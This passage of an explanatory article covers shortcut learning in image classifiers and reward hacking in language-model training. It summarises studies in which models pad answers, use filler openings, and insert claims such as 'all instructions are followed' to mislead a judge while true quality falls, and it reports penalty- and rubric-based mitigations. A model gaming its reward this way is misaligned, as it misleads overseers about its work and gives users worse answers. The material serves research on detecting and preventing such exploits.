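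These side effects are much smaller than those for cats and dogs because the network relied more on the bird than on either cue. If every bird were equally easy to recognise, the measured weights would imply no errors. The errors come from the harder birds, so Alavi tests the theory by the direction of each change, not its size. Twelve of the 16 changes were at least one point and went the same way in every run, and all twelve went in the predicted direction.

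Reliance on the uncovered cue rose this time. After Alavi covered the background, the watermark's effect on the output rose from 2.6 to 3.3 units. After Alavi covered the watermark, the background's effect rose from 4.4 to 5.0. But the scale of the output varies between networks, and in the second case the effect of the bird itself rose proportionally more than the background's, from 9.3 to 11.2.

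A repeat of the experiment with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, separates the two explanations better. When Alavi retrained the whole network with the background covered, the watermark's effect rose from 2.6 to 4.0 units, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points on images where only the watermark misled. When Alavi retrained only the last layer, accuracy on those images fell by 6.7 points even though the watermark's effect fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Designers therefore can't tell from an increase in errors alone whether a network relies more on an unprotected cue, although retraining the whole network may increase both errors and reliance.

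### Edits that damage the core

All of this assumes that editing an image changes only the shortcut. An automatic editor may sometimes change the bird too. Because the label stays the same, the core then looks less reliable and gets less weight.

In the example with weights of 3, 2 and 4, the core matches the label in about 95 percent of training images. If the designers have covered only B, and about 8 percent of their edits swap the core for the opposite kind, the core matches the label only 88 percent of the time. Its weight drops to 2, which is too low to outweigh A. If they have covered both shortcuts, neither one opposes the core, and they can tolerate bad edits in fewer than half of the images.

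The bird photographs showed the same contrast. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other kind in 5 percent of the edited images. When the edits covered only the background, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent, lower than with no edits. When they covered both cues, it fell only from 98.2 to 96.8 percent.

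## Penalties added during language-model training

A language model in training is harder to analyse than an image classifier, because it writes the responses it learns from. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so a habit that raises the score can go from rare to nearly universal.

### How the score rises while quality falls

A *reward model* is a neural network that scores each response with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, adjusting it until the response a person preferred usually scores higher. In the standard version, if one response scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A lead of 0.5 points gives a 62 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent.

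The language model then writes a group of responses to each prompt. The training algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. This process repeats for hundreds of steps.

In *reward hacking*, a language model learns to raise its score without improving its responses. A habit that does this is called an *exploit*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the problem to compression. The reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better responses. Later, the language model writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. The usual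 sign of reward hacking is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls.

### Twenty penalties for a counsellor

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried patching exploits as they appeared. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on two separate tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the writing reward model on people's preferences between stories.

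Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent responses with their scores and looked for flaws that the high-scoring ones shared. It could add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checked every response against the list and subtracted 0.5 points for each penalty that applied. A penalty left the list after a step in which no response triggered it. As with the penalty on pumping water, an exploit that adds more than 0.5 points to the score still produces a net gain.

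The researchers measured counselling quality with MindEval, which rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and writing quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored out of 100.

| | Counselling, no penalties | Counselling, penalties | Writing, no penalties | Writing, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quality during training | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final quality | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
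| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training without penalties earned higher scores from the reward model but produced worse responses. Quality fell from its peak both with and without penalties, but the drop was smaller with them (0.12 points instead of 0.32 in counselling, and 1.6 instead of 4.1 in writing). Some of the drop may be noise, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

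The same model wrote the penalties and judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the flaws it had named. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the advantage from penalties was 0.45 points with the original judge and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two.

The second model wrote 20 penalties for counselling. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, opening with filler, offering patients a menu of options, and telling patients what they had realised before they said it themselves. At the end of training, replies from the model trained without penalties triggered more than four of the 20 on average, while replies from the model trained with them triggered fewer than two. In the writing task, the model trained without penalties used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the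 prompt.

The 20 penalties cover only the exploits that the second model identified, so these counts miss any others. MindEval's separate criteria measure quality more broadly. The largest gain from penalties, 1.14 points, was in how natural and unformulaic the replies were, which is close to what the penalties targeted. Scores on the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so there is no sign that the penalties shifted damage onto those qualities.

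### Whether other exploits took over

Most of these penalties block particular methods, much as a rule against using a farm's north well blocks only one source of water. A counselling model that can no longer pad its replies in one way may pad them in another.

At step 25, the second model penalized replies that padded a simple activity with scientific explanation. It added penalties for closely related kinds of over-explaining at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. This could be an example of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, or the second model may have described one habit five times. A check for duplicates should have prevented such repetition, but the penalties from steps 25 and 177 both mention explanations of the nervous system.

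If the concentration claim is right, an exploit that has no penalty should also grow faster as others are penalized. Baldo and colleagues didn't test this, but one of their measurements is relevant. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. In the run with penalties, it rose in the same way until step 47, when a penalty on filler openings, which gives "Okay, so" as an example, was added after five others. Those five don't seem to have made the habit spread faster. This is only one habit in one pair of runs, and the comparison doesn't cover the period when the list of penalties was longer.

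Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. From the responses written during training, they built about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred response had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the other triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and retrained the reward model. On test pairs, the new reward model was 78.6 percent accurate, compared with 78.5 percent for the old one. But when they restarted language-model training using only the new model's scores, it failed in the same way, with MindEval rising and then falling while the score kept going up.

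They describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones. One of the first new penalties was for replies that ended a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night.", whereas many of the original penalties were for padding. However, at least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, and "stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists. The extra data seems to have removed some of the old biases and left others.

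With either reward model, the kinds of exploits partly changed when penalties were added, but quality was still higher than without them. Neither result shows whether each remaining exploit became more intense. If one exploit replaces another that does the same damage, the damage has been displaced but not concentrated. To detect concentration, researchers would need to track the same unpenalized exploits under short and long lists of penalties.

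In some experiments, blocking a single exploit was enough. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model learned to insert claims such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead its judge. Adding two criteria for the judge to check for such tricks ended the problem in those experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty on each detected exploit let true performance recover and keep improving. That method needs a reliable way to detect the exploit during training. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues closed loopholes one after another in simulated rule systems. But new ones kept accumulating over 100 rounds, although scores mostly peaked early.

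### Qualities that a rubric leaves out

Some developers replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A quality that isn't on the list adds nothing to the reward, as with the unevaluated dimensions in Wang and Huang's effort model.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to such qualities in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92 percent of criteria. The panel then compared the model's answers from before and after training. It preferred the later answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the earlier answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

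On a seven-point scale, the ratings without rubrics changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent rewarded it for making true claims or leaving out unwanted material. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share they met of criteria that checked for false claims or unwanted material fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses also grew longer and included more false claims.

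Conciseness fell most, as expected, because every fact added for completeness makes an answer longer. The drop in correctness is less expected. A longer answer has more chances to be wrong, but a model could in principle add only true facts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and suggest changing the rubrics' weights as a next step. Their results show that neglected qualities can fall below their starting level, but they compared only different judges, not rubrics of different lengths, so they can't show how the fall depends on the number of criteria.

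With a weaker judge, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited a criterion. Accepting a partial answer, inferring something the response never stated, and accepting a related but different point each accounted for roughly a third. These shares barely changed during training. Nobody penalized the exploits here, so the result is a useful contrast with the counselling experiment, although types of judging error aren't the same as habits of writing.

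In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of rubric criteria from the reward at each training step. Without this change, their medical model's quality, as graded by a stronger judge on a separate benchmark, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240. It averaged 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600, even though the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising. Removing about half the criteria raised the late average to 30.1 percent in medicine, and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Removing 60 percent, which they tried only in medicine, left quality half a point below ordinary training.

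At any given step, this method rewards fewer criteria, which in the effort model could draw effort away from the rest. But the selection keeps changing, so no criterion goes unrewarded for long, and no trick for satisfying one criterion earns a reward every time. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate good responses from bad, the late average fell to 27.0 percent. They suggest that this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

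Random removal is less effective when criteria are duplicated. If two criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50 percent chance of removal, at least one survives 75 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria together lowers that chance to 50 percent, and improved quality further in both subjects.

### Several rewards in one score

A language model can sacrifice one of the qualities it is rewarded for, as the restaurant agent did with satisfaction. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan et al., 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by about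 0.70, four times the drop in accuracy.

A short, tidy, wrong answer scores two points out of three. Once most responses in a group look like that, training has few correct answers to reinforce, and accuracy is hard to recover.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of whichever reward is lagging, unstable or stalled. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems for one of their models, Qwen3-4B.

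| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights improved accuracy but worsened format and length. In a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, they raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 and lowered the other two by less than a point each. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the model as well as on the rewards.

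### Does the number of penalties matter?

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of penalized behaviours and measured the effect on the unpenalized ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues came closest in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), but they varied the strength of a single penalty. They trained a small language model with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), four times at each setting.

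Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest penalty. Between the same two settings, the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and its tendency to give in when users disagreed did not change beyond the margin of error. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

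Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit length moved to confidence, partly because a length penalty discourages hedging. But a response can lose its hedges just by getting shorter. In that case, the reward for confidence may not have gained influence, much as Alavi's classifiers could make new errors without a change in their weights.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. They prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses can't distinguish these two outcomes, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. In the proof, the same correction to the same reward model succeeds or fails depending on which language model training starts from.

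The effect of a reward depends on the starting model. Training often includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each response is then proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*reward*/*β*), where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose *β* is 1, length and confidence each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward adds one point per unit of each. Training then raises average confidence by 1 plus the correlation between length and confidence in the original model.

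If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5 without a penalty and by 1 with a penalty that exactly cancels the reward for length. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, confidence rises by 1 with or without the penalty. If the correlation is +0.5, the penalty reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. These cases correspond respectively to the farm's substitutes, independent attributes and complements.

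The example extends to many penalties. Suppose the reward model favours ten habits, and each pair has a correlation of −0.1. With *k* habits still unpenalized, each of those rises by

1 − 0.1(*k* − 1)

Each remaining habit worsens by 0.1 with no penalties, 0.6 with five and 1.0 with nine. Every new penalty therefore adds the same 0.1, whereas the increases kept growing under the farm's fixed requirement. With correlations of +0.1, every new penalty would instead make the remaining habits milder by 0.1. Developers could estimate these correlations from the original model's responses before adding any penalties, though real training may not follow bell curves or reach the ideal case.

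Researchers already have most of what they need for a direct test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding half a point whenever a response showed a chosen habit, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. It tended to do so sooner when the habit already correlated with good answers, which suggests that displaced exploitation might move to such habits first. In most of the six, the habit then spread quickly and task performance fell. For example, a model trained to follow instructions scored 23.7 on a test of that skill when the judge favored self-praise, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias.

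Each run had only one planted bias, so penalizing it could not strengthen a second planted bias. The researchers say the design can be extended to several. Planting ten biases and penalizing one, then three, then nine would show how fast the unpenalized ones grow.
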